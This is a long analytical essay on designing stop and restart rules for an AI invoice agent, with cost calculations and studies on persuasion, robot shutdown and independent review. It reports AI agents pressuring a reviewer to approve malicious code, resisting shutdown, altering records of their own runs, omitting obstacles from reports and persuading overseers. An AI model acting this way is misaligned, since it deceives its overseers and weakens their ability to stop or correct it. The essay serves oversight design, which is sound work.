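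Graded halts, such as the temporary hold modelled on Toyota's cord, let a worried operator act without calling the panel. Suppose holding all payments for an hour costs £100, and a colleague who checks them during the hold has a 50% chance of catching a real fault. At the earlier costs, the hold is the cheapest choice when the chance that the agent is unsafe is between about 1% and 17%. Above that, the operator should halt the agent fully. Without the hold, the threshold for a full halt was 10%, so graded halts let operators act on weaker suspicions and reduce the number of full halts.

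| Type of halt | When to use it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour hold on payments | An operator is worried but has weak evidence | A colleague who has checked the payments; if nobody does, it becomes a full halt |
| Full halt by mistake | An operator meant to stop a different agent | The duty officer |
| Full halt for a suspected fault | There is strong evidence, or a second hold on the same day | Two approvers |
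| Full halt after a loss | Money or records are missing | Two approvers, at least one from outside the agent's team |

Operators may choose a hold over a full halt to avoid the panel. When there is a 40% chance that the agent is unsafe, a hold costs £3,700 on average and a full halt £1,200. Facts that anyone can check, such as missing money or a second hold, should therefore trigger a full halt automatically. The duty officer's fast track should likewise be limited to reasons that can be checked, such as "the operator pressed the wrong button", which the officer can confirm with the operator and the log. Judgements such as "it's probably fine" should go to the panel.

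A company that halts its agent seven times a year can review every override, but a large hospital can't. Staff at Rikshospitalet made over a million record look-ups in October 2010, and if 15% were self-authorised, reviewing those for one minute each would have taken 2,500 hours. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, found that reviewing even a few percent of such entries would be a very large job. Software can narrow the search. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital, a program analysed about 7.3 million look-ups and gave 150 especially high scores for unusual behaviour, and managers followed up 29.

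Reviews can also deter people from justified overrides. Hystad cites a survey in which 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of being logged had stopped them from reading confidential information they should have read for their work. A manager who expects a hostile review may leave a safe agent off while suppliers go unpaid, or borrow a password so that there is no override to review. Reviewers should therefore first ask what made the override necessary. If, for example, approvers are never available on Friday afternoons, the company should change the rota.

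## How an agent can influence the people who decide

In practice, an agent may greatly affect the judgement of its operators and approvers, because they read its reports, question it in a chat window and rely on its work every day. The invoice example has so far included faults, deadlines and dishonest colleagues, but not this influence.

Suppose the agent has begun to overpay a builder. Its daily summary may leave out the payments that failed a check, so nobody sees a reason to stop it. If an operator asks about an odd payment, the agent may answer within a second with a dozen reasons why the payment is correct. The operator may also like the agent and feel bad about switching it off. The company may have let go of the clerks who used to pay suppliers by hand, so if the agent stops, no suppliers get paid. Once the agent has been stopped, it may argue for a restart. Even if most people who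 read its case are unconvinced, one may be sympathetic, and under some rules one person can restart it.

An agent can do all of this without a plan. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, and people often prefer answers that please them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users excessively, and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. An agent trained to finish tasks may also treat a doubtful reviewer as an obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that pressed a real software reviewer to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The reviewer refused. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but an agent without that tendency could still influence its operators in all of these ways.

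### Evidence that the agent supplies

An agent's omissions are much harder for an operator to notice than its false statements. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

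The invoice agent might do something similar. If it can't open the file of confirmed bank details and uses the details in an email instead, it may log only "paid". An operator who reads a hundred such lines has no reason to pick out that one. The students in Skitka's study often missed events that their computer aid didn't flag.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that an obviously wrong output may do no harm, because the operator will correct it, whereas a plausible but misleading one may cause the operator to miss something critical. It argues that companies should test human review as they would any other security control, instead of assuming that it works. How well review works depends on the reviewers' workload, time pressure and access to independent evidence, among other things. The paper says that more research is needed on how to keep review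 effective when the AI system decides what evidence people see.

Several approvers can all make the same mistake if they look at the same false evidence. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The signers approved what the page showed as a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but their signatures gave the thieves control of one of them.

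The three people who approved Citibank's mistaken payment had misunderstood an accurate screen. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped Bybit's signers, who understood their screen, because the information on it was false.

An AI agent that writes the restart panel's summary is in a similar position to the human thieves, but it doesn't have to break into anything. If the agent wrongly reports that the forged account number is gone from its notes, three approvers who read only the summary provide no more protection than one.

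### People asked to switch off a robot

Even an operator with accurate information may be reluctant to act on it. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with a movable face. A researcher in another room controlled the robot, which gave either good or poor advice and was either polite or pushy.

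The instructions said that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot started begging to stay on. To switch it off, participants had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it fell silent.

All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others:

| | Polite robot | Pushy robot |
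|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| **Poor advice** | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

These averages come from groups of only eight to eleven people and include time spent listening to the robot. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting them. Every robot begged, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference. If an agent is losing £1,500 a minute, the 23 seconds between the shortest and longest averages would cost about £570. That is much less than the £12,000 the company lost in the earlier example while an operator opened the alert and looked for the right control.

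*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of a robot's begging separately. 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions about their tastes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot objected. It said "Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was scared.

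When the robot objected, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with one of 42 when it stayed silent. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one, this time measured from when the robot had finished speaking.

Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to go against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, feared doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a free choice. An operator who isn't sure what the stop button will do may also hesitate, however they feel about the agent.

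The robot joked and talked about its likes and dislikes with some participants and was strictly businesslike with the others. This made no significant difference to how many left it on. People hesitated longest (14.4 seconds) when the businesslike robot objected to being switched off, compared with 6.2 seconds when the chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a robot that had talked only about the task. If so, an agent that has only discussed invoices could still unsettle an operator by pleading to stay on.

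The objection barely slowed people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) describes a similar result from *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), in which people with positive attitudes were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. A company that appoints its keenest users as operators may therefore be choosing the people who will find it hardest to stop the agent.

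Everyone in the 2007 experiment switched the robot off, but 30% of those who heard the robot object in the 2018 experiment left it on. This may be because the 2007 participants were told to switch it off, while the 2018 participants could choose. That is only a guess, since the robots and participants also differed, but it matters for stop rules because an operator who may stop an agent has a choice, while a written rule to stop it after any payment of more than £5,000 to a new account is closer to an instruction.

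People can react strongly even when the machine makes no plea. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work, then to switch it off. Most students described the arm as having died when its motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, but as having gone to sleep when it first folded slowly inwards. A gentler shutdown might make people more willing to use the button again. But the students who saw the gentler shutdown found the arm more likeable and intelligent, and in the Mastermind experiment people hesitated longer before switching off a robot with those qualities. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

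A machine can also persuade people to carry on with something they want to stop. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people practised a visual search task until they asked to stop, and a coach then urged them several times to continue. They went on for up to 11 minutes when the coach was a robot, though they complied more with a human. A second study found the same in a population used to a strict chain of command. How human the robot looked made little difference, and one of the robots was a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The participants were deciding whether to stop their own practice, not whether to switch off the coach. But if an operator delayed a stop for 11 minutes because the agent kept asking for a little more time, the company would lose £16,500 at the earlier rate.

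All of these experiments used physical robots that people had just encountered for the first time. An invoice agent has no face or body to make people feel sorry for it, but its operators may work with it for years.

### Products that people don't want to lose

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide some evidence about software without a body. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when users said goodbye. In roughly two out of five cases, the app tried to keep them from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something to show them. In experiments, such replies increased chatting after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

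Leaving a chat is a much smaller step than halting an agent, and the user can return at any time, but an operator might still recognise the pattern. An agent that answers "Are you sure? I've just found something odd in the builder's account" when told to stop gives the operator a reason, possibly a genuine one, to keep it running for another few minutes.

Users can also put pressure on the people who decide whether to restart an agent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

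OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o for product reasons, not because of a dangerous fault, so bringing it back didn't overrule a safety decision. Some of the protesters weren't attached to the model but preferred its writing or had built their work around it. The case shows that customers can get a withdrawn model restored quickly, but not whether they would have succeeded if OpenAI had said the model was unsafe. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which suggests that such pressure has limits.

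An agent can also become hard to stop even if nobody likes it. Suppose the company has dismissed the clerks who could pay suppliers by hand, so a false stop now costs £6,000 instead of £2,000. When a false stop costs more than about £3,700, a lone alarmed operator should leave the agent running, as with a slow restart.

The company made the agent harder to stop when it dismissed the clerks, though it probably didn't think of the dismissals as a safety decision. Nobody has misled this operator, and training the operator to resist persuasion wouldn't change the answer.

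### How persuasive AI systems are

An operator who questions an agent about an odd payment gives it a chance to argue. In a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had about 80% higher odds of changing its opponents' minds than human debaters did when it was given basic facts about those opponents, such as their age and politics.

Newer models have been more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved people's views on British political questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.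 Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it.

The AI systems also changed what people did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI system gave 21p more on average than those who chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 7p.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the groups that made more claims were more persuasive.

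The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political topics. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it also found that models persuade people more by giving them a lot of information, even when some of it is untrue, than by tailoring arguments to them.

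This is a problem for an approver with a deadline, because checking 37 claims at five minutes each takes about three hours. An approver who checks only the first five may be reassured to find them all correct. In the earlier example, an approver with doubts put the chance that the agent was unsafe at 15%, and the threshold was 10%. A shift of a little over five percentage points would change that person's vote, although points on a political opinion scale aren't directly comparable with probabilities.

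Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, usually after about ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is little reassurance for a restart panel, because approvers sign soon after they read the case. It would be more useful to know how much of the effect remains the next day, but the study didn't measure that.

The effect on operators may well be smaller. The participants were answering surveys about politics and would lose nothing if they were wrong, whereas an operator can check the bank statement to see whether the payment was right. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). And the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, which a company presumably wouldn't tell its invoice agent to do. On the other hand, these conversations were between strangers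 and lasted a median of 14 minutes, while an operator may have trusted the agent's answers for months.

### Influence on groups

A restart panel decides as a group, and its members may correct each other's mistakes or pass them on. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave 25 teams of three students an AI assistant for a trivia game without telling them that it would start working against them partway through. The teams did worse as a result, even though they relied on the assistant less as it made more mistakes.

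The students learned the right answer after every question, but approvers may not find out for weeks that an agent misled them, and may never find out if nobody audits the payments. They would therefore have less reason to lose trust in the agent.

AI can also help a group make better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information that the others lacked, and the group had to combine it to find the right answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without help, and in 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement.

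The facilitator in the study by Córdova and colleagues didn't know which candidate was best, so it had no answer to promote. They didn't test a facilitator with an interest in the result. The facilitator also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. Unanimity is helpful if the members have pooled what they know, but a restart panel treats it as evidence that the agent is safe. If the agent under review wrote the summaries, it could leave out a doubt that one approver had raised, and the panel might agree because of that omission.

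The number of agents in a group may also matter. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that paired people and AI agents at random for 40 rounds. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but accepted it as it became normal in the group. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs.

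This game had no right answer and the players had nothing to lose, so it shows how people adopt words but not how they judge risks. But words can affect decisions. If six agents all describe a missing £4,000 as a "reconciliation difference", the approvers may adopt the term, which sounds much less urgent than "theft".

Agreement between agents can also persuade people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people were more likely to accept an argument if another AI system in the same conversation had just accepted it than if that system remained unconvinced. A panel might give too much weight to a second agent's approval of the first agent's restart report, especially if both run on the same model.

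None of these groups consisted of professional operators or had the power to stop a real agent. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent can talk its operators out of stopping it or persuade a panel to restart it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) likewise says that researchers have not yet studied this threat systematically.

### What influence would do to the example

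Without such measurements, the company can only calculate the effect of an assumed amount of influence. If that influence cut each operator's chance of stopping an unsafe agent from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that at least one of the five would stop it would fall from 0.83 to 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

This assumption is pessimistic. It means the agent prevents two thirds of the stops that each operator would have made, whereas the objecting robot in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment prevented fewer than a third. An effect of that size would cut each operator's chance to about 0.21 and the group's to 0.69.

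Suppose that influence also raises each approver's chance of approving an unsafe agent from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows the effect when all three approvers must agree to a restart.

| | Before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five operators stops an unsafe agent | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Three independent approvers all approve an unsafe agent | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| The same, with one shared judgement half the time | 0.104 | 0.232 |

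The agent's influence makes a wrongful restart eight times as likely when three approvers judge independently, but only about twice as likely when they share a judgement half the time. Independent approvers are still safer. Even when the agent has influenced them, they are less likely to approve a wrongful restart (0.064) than uninfluenced approvers who share a judgement half the time (0.104).

In this example, influencing the operators costs more than influencing the approvers. If the agent influenced the operators, mistakes under the one-person stop rule would cost an average of £594 a week instead of £334, even if false alarms fell in the same proportion as real stops. Influencing only the approvers would add about £42 a week in wrongful restarts if they judge independently, and £96 if they share a judgement half the time. The panel meets only after somebody has stopped the agent, so it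 can't help in the weeks when nobody does.

An agent that influences its operators also makes them less likely to stop it again after a wrongful restart. In the earlier calculation, the chance that they would do so cut the expected loss from £18,000 to about £3,000. If that chance falls to 0.41, the expected loss is about £10,600. A company that requires fewer signatures for a restart because its operators are watching should therefore check that they would still stop the agent after working with it for a year.

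### Winning people over one at a time

An agent that influences people individually has to dissuade every operator who would otherwise stop it, but to be restarted it has to win over only as many approvers as the rule requires. The next table assumes that operators it wins over never stop it, that approvers it wins over always approve restarting it, and that everyone else judges independently, as before.

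| People won over | Any of five operators stops an unsafe agent | Unsafe agent restarted, three of three | Unsafe agent restarted, any two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.8% | 26% |
| One | 76% | 4% | 59% |
| Two | 66% | 20% | 100% |
| Three | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 30% | – | 100% |
| Five | 0% | – | 100% |

The one-person stop rule resists this kind of influence well. Even if the agent has persuaded four of the five operators, the fifth is as likely to stop it as a single operator working alone.

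A rule that lets any two of five approvers restart the agent is much more fragile. Winning over one approver more than doubles the chance of a wrongful restart, and winning over two guarantees it. An approver who is won over may have used the agent for years without trouble and sincerely believe that the alarm was false, without being gullible or corrupt.

Emergency permissions are weaker still, because they allow one person to restart the agent alone. If ten managers hold such a permission and each has a 5% chance of being receptive to the agent's case, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is receptive. An agent that sends all ten the same urgent message about unpaid suppliers would reach any receptive manager without needing to know who it was.

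The stop rule loses much of this advantage when the agent influences the operators through a source they share. If all five read the same misleading dashboard, the agent doesn't have to persuade each of them separately. If the operators share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, influence that cuts each operator's chance of stopping the agent from 30% to 10% cuts the chance that at least one of them stops it from 57% to 25%.

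A fully halted agent can't send the approvers new messages, but they may still read the reports it wrote earlier, or hear from staff who miss it and suppliers waiting to be paid. An engineer may also ask another copy of the same model to draft the case for restarting it. The approvers would then again be relying on the model whose behaviour they are supposed to judge.

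## Keeping restart approvers independent of the agent

If the invoice agent's influence raises each approver's chance of wrongly approving a restart from 20% to 40%, the average cost of mistakes with two independent approvers rises from £486 to about £1,160 per halt. Preventing that influence is worth up to £680 per halt, or about £4,700 a year at seven halts a year. Safeguards that cost more than this aren't worth buying for the invoice agent, though they might be for an agent that could lose millions.

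The closest existing model for a restart panel is the data monitoring committee, which reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and advises whether it should continue. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics early, describes a typical committee of two clinicians and a statistician who work at other hospitals or departments and had no part in designing the study. Trial protocols are only weak evidence, because they set out rules without measuring whether the rules lead to better decisions. An AI agent can also write to the people deciding whether to restart it, a problem that trial committees don't face with a medical treatment.

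### No contact with the approvers

Even after a halt, the agent's arguments can reach the approvers if an engineer forwards its explanation. Banks have a similar problem when they send staff on compulsory leave so that a colleague can take over their work and notice any fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised 2025) tells banks to cut off the absent employee's remote access and says they can control indirect access by not letting colleagues carry out that employee's instructions. A company could likewise forbid engineers to pass on the agent's account of why it was halted.

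Keeping the agent from communicating with restart approvers protects them from persuasion and pity. No one seems to have compared restart panels that hear from the agent with panels that don't, so the evidence is indirect. More people left a robot on when it objected to being switched off, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. The rule is easy to enforce, but approvers lose an explanation that may be true and could save them hours.

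### Records and tests the agent can't change

Keeping an agent from contacting the people who approve its restart achieves little if it can edit the evidence they review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to pass, and reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI has found agents trying to alter the records of their own runs. It also says that METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

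The company should send a copy of every action to a log that the agent's credentials can't edit, and run restart tests on a machine the agent can't reach. The bank's own list of payments is better than this log because the agent plays no part in writing it. The one-time setup might take an engineer a few days.

Someone also has to turn the records into evidence that approvers can use. For clinical trials, Fleming and colleagues recommend an independent statistical group that knows the study well enough to give the committee reliable and readable results. The engineer who repaired the agent knows it well but isn't independent, so a different engineer should run the tests.

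Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to.

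If an agent's written reasoning reveals 80% of faults, finding nothing suspicious in it multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by five. If the reasoning reveals only 40%, finding nothing multiplies those odds by less than two. A written plan to deceive someone is still a strong reason to keep the agent off, but approvers should give less and less weight to the absence of one.

### Conditions written before the halt

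Once an agent is off and suppliers are complaining, a requirement to find the cause can easily weaken into a requirement to find a likely cause. Writing the restart conditions in advance makes it harder for anyone, including the agent, to argue for weaker ones. Trial committees also set their standards in advance. For example, the ATHENIAN committee's charter sets a statistical threshold at which the committee may recommend stopping.

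In 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in a cyber test took action against real people. It said that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor in real time, and rethink how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity.

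AISI, which wanted to resume, chose these conditions itself after the halt. But it published them before finishing the work, so outsiders could compare the result with what it had promised. They could not do this with the government's order on Fable 5 because the order was not published.

Nobody can foresee every fault, so the restart conditions have to be general, such as a test that the unrepaired agent fails and the repaired one passes. After a halt, any approver should be able to add a condition, but removing one should require written agreement from someone who isn't on the panel and doesn't manage the agent.

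### Separate answers, then a discussion

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hiding the decision with showing it, using records of 1,119,191 women.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. In centres that hid the decision, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% in centres that showed it. There was no clear difference in how many cancers the readers found. The centres also differed in other ways, so hiding the decision may not fully explain these results.

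Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman swayed the second reader by only about five percentage points, and seeing that the first reader had *not* recalled her made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring about restart approvers who see a colleague's approval. But readers clear about 95% of women, so an all-clear gives the next reader little information. An approval to restart an agent after an alarm may influence the next approver more.

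Hiding answers takes almost no effort, as long as the software enforces it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British systems let the second reader choose to see the first reader's opinion.

Approvers should still talk afterwards. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Pairs who worked together were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for individuals. The pairs also did better than the combined answers of two students working separately.

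The IDEA protocol has people answer alone, discuss, and then answer alone again. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people used it to judge whether published findings would replicate, and 80% of them moved towards the right answer after the discussion. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found that people improved on two thirds of the questions where they changed their best estimate. It also found little sign of groupthink, perhaps because the discussion didn't aim at consensus.

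In Schikora's bribery game, by contrast, most disagreements between officials ended in a corrupt deal. The results probably differ because the students and forecasters had no reason to want a wrong answer. Discussion among approvers is therefore much safer when they gain nothing from the restart.

### Outsiders and rotation

The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays the checkers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

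In a two-year experiment, researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of development research, independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the fee, the rechecks or the bonus mattered most.

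The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, but that alone hadn't made them honest. An outside accountant hired by the agent's own department for each restart may want to be hired again. It is better for someone else to pick the accountant, pay a fixed fee and occasionally have a second firm recheck a decision. But a fee of £500 per halt would use up most of the £680 that independence is worth in the example, so the company might use the accountant only for halts where money has gone missing.

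"Independent" also needs a definition. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery*, a trial protocol, bars committee members who have financial ties to the sponsor or who, in the past three years, have collaborated with the research team or been its mentors or students. Members must report new conflicts within 48 hours. A company could exclude anyone who has built, bought or managed the agent in the past three years, and should record each approver's remaining ties. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found that published children's trials commonly named committee members without stating their affiliations or whether they were independent, which leaves readers little basis for checking their independence.

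The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* says that a data monitoring committee's recommendations don't bind the clinical trial's sponsor. A restart panel needs the power to make binding decisions, or the manager who wants the agent restarted can ignore it.

Rotating approvers has less support. Since 2002, US law has required audit firms to change the lead partner on each client at least every five years. CFO Dive reports that two academic studies found no material improvement in audit quality after the change. Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that Congress's auditors also doubted the case for making companies change the whole firm, because of the expense and the loss of the old firm's knowledge.

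Approvers who deal with the agent only when it halts have little attachment to it. Operators work with it every day, so rotating operators would limit attachment more than rotating approvers would. But experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agent more often than new users do, so a company that replaced all five operators at once might get fewer stops. Replacing one every few months would be safer.

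### Waiting before the restart

A compulsory wait gives approvers time to recover from a persuasive argument or pressure from an impatient director. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments that compared AI systems with elite debaters didn't measure how much of the persuasive effect remained the next day.

A one-day wait also costs about £690 per halt if each day without the agent costs £1,000 and 69% of halted agents are safe. That is slightly more than the wait would save even if it removed all of the agent's influence on two approvers. If clerks can pay urgent bills by hand and a day's delay costs £200, the wait costs about £140 per halt and is worthwhile if it removes at least a fifth of that influence.

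The Federal Reserve asks banks to make compulsory leave at least two consecutive weeks, and always long enough for pending transactions to clear. A restart panel could similarly wait until the payments the agent made before the halt have settled and someone has checked them against the bank statement. If that takes one night, it adds little time to the investigation.

### Permission that runs out

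A halt should last until someone ends it, but permission to run can expire on a fixed date. Unless approvers renew the permission by then, the software blocks the agent's credentials. A restart panel never meets if the agent has lulled every operator into leaving it running, and the expiry date addresses that weakness.

Suppose a hidden fault starts about once a year and loses £1,500 a week until a renewal review finds it, and each review costs £300. With reviews every T weeks, the yearly cost is:

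£300 × 52/T + £1,500 × T/2

That comes to £16,350 with weekly reviews, £6,900 with reviews every four weeks and £10,300 with reviews every twelve weeks. Four or five weeks is the cheapest interval. The formula assumes that the review always finds the fault, which is optimistic for a routine check.

Only analogy supports letting an agent's permission lapse, and the nearest example is the review schedule of a trial committee. The ATHENIAN committee meets after 40, 100 and 200 patients, and it recommended continuing after its first two meetings, in May 2023 and October 2025. A review every 12 months would have spaced the meetings very differently. Counting patients ties each review to how much has happened. A company could do the same by letting permission lapse after four weeks or £100,000 of payments, whichever comes first, so that an agent that suddenly pays out three times as much gets an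 early review.

A company could even give its agent compulsory leave, with clerks paying the suppliers for two weeks a year. Most frauds need the wrongdoer to be constantly present, according to the Federal Reserve, and ACFE lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign, with a median loss of $250,000. The clerks might notice an invoice that the agent had been wrongly approving every month. They would also stay in practice, which keeps the cost of false stops low. At £1,000 a day, ten working days without the agent would cost £10,000, so this makes sense only if planning ahead and hiring temporary staff greatly reduce that cost.

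### When approvers need to question the agent

Sometimes investigators can trace the cause only by using the agent's own account. Trial committees manage a similar conflict by splitting their meetings. In *Investigating non-inferiority of internet-delivered versus face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I)*, the people running the trial attend an open session, then leave while the committee meets alone.

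An investigator could question a copy of the agent that has no credentials and no network connection. Approvers send in their questions, and the investigator returns each answer with any record that confirms or contradicts it. If the agent says that the builder emailed new bank details on Monday, the approvers get the email. The investigator leaves out answers that nobody can check. After the approvers have submitted their separate answers on the restart, they can read the full transcript in case the investigator left out something important. The investigator shouldn't have a vote because they are still exposed to the agent's arguments.

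The same split helps when the people who understand the agent best are its daily users. They can explain how it usually behaves in the open session and then leave. Losing their votes may not matter much. In the workshops that *Expert Status and Performance* describes, the group's average estimate was about as good as that of its best-regarded member, or better. If the remaining approvers don't know enough to decide, they can bring in an outside expert. Slides from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, recommend this when a trial committee is considering stopping a trial, with the outside experts joining the closed session.

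### Too few people

A firm with six employees may not have two people who are independent of the agent, but one may be enough. In the example, the odds that a halted agent is safe are 2.2 to 1. If one careful approver agrees to the restart, the odds rise to 9.9 to 1, just above the 9 to 1 needed for a full restart.

If the only available approver uses the agent every day and would wrongly approve it 40% of the time, an approval raises the odds that the agent is safe to only 4.9 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance that it is unsafe. That is too high for a full restart, but well below the 36% that was acceptable when the agent could lose only £1,800. A small firm can therefore make up for a weak approver by restarting the agent with a low spending limit. It could also ask its bookkeeper to approve restarts, or swap approvers with another small firm.

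The Federal Reserve similarly lets small banks rotate tasks continuously instead of requiring employees to take time away. It also expects any bank that grants an exception to document it and tell its internal auditors.

### AI systems as approvers

An AI reviewer is cheap and always available, and it has no bonus that depends on the restart. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, or as other AI reviewers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two answers to a question. Three leading models from different companies were right more than nine times in ten on average, but all three erred on the same question 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three votes carried about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

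The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which under the earlier formula is equivalent to sharing one judgement 56% of the time. If three AI approvers each wrongly approved 20% of unsafe agents, all three would approve 11.6% of them, compared with 0.8% if the approvers were independent. Judging a restart is a different task from comparing answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

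Using an AI reviewer from a different company may not make it much more independent of the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped about as much between leading models from different companies as among three Google models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The problem may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

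Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models shared few errors with leading ones. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading models doubled the independent evidence in the panel's votes. But on one of two question sets, the mixed panel's majority was right slightly less often than the three leading models from different companies.

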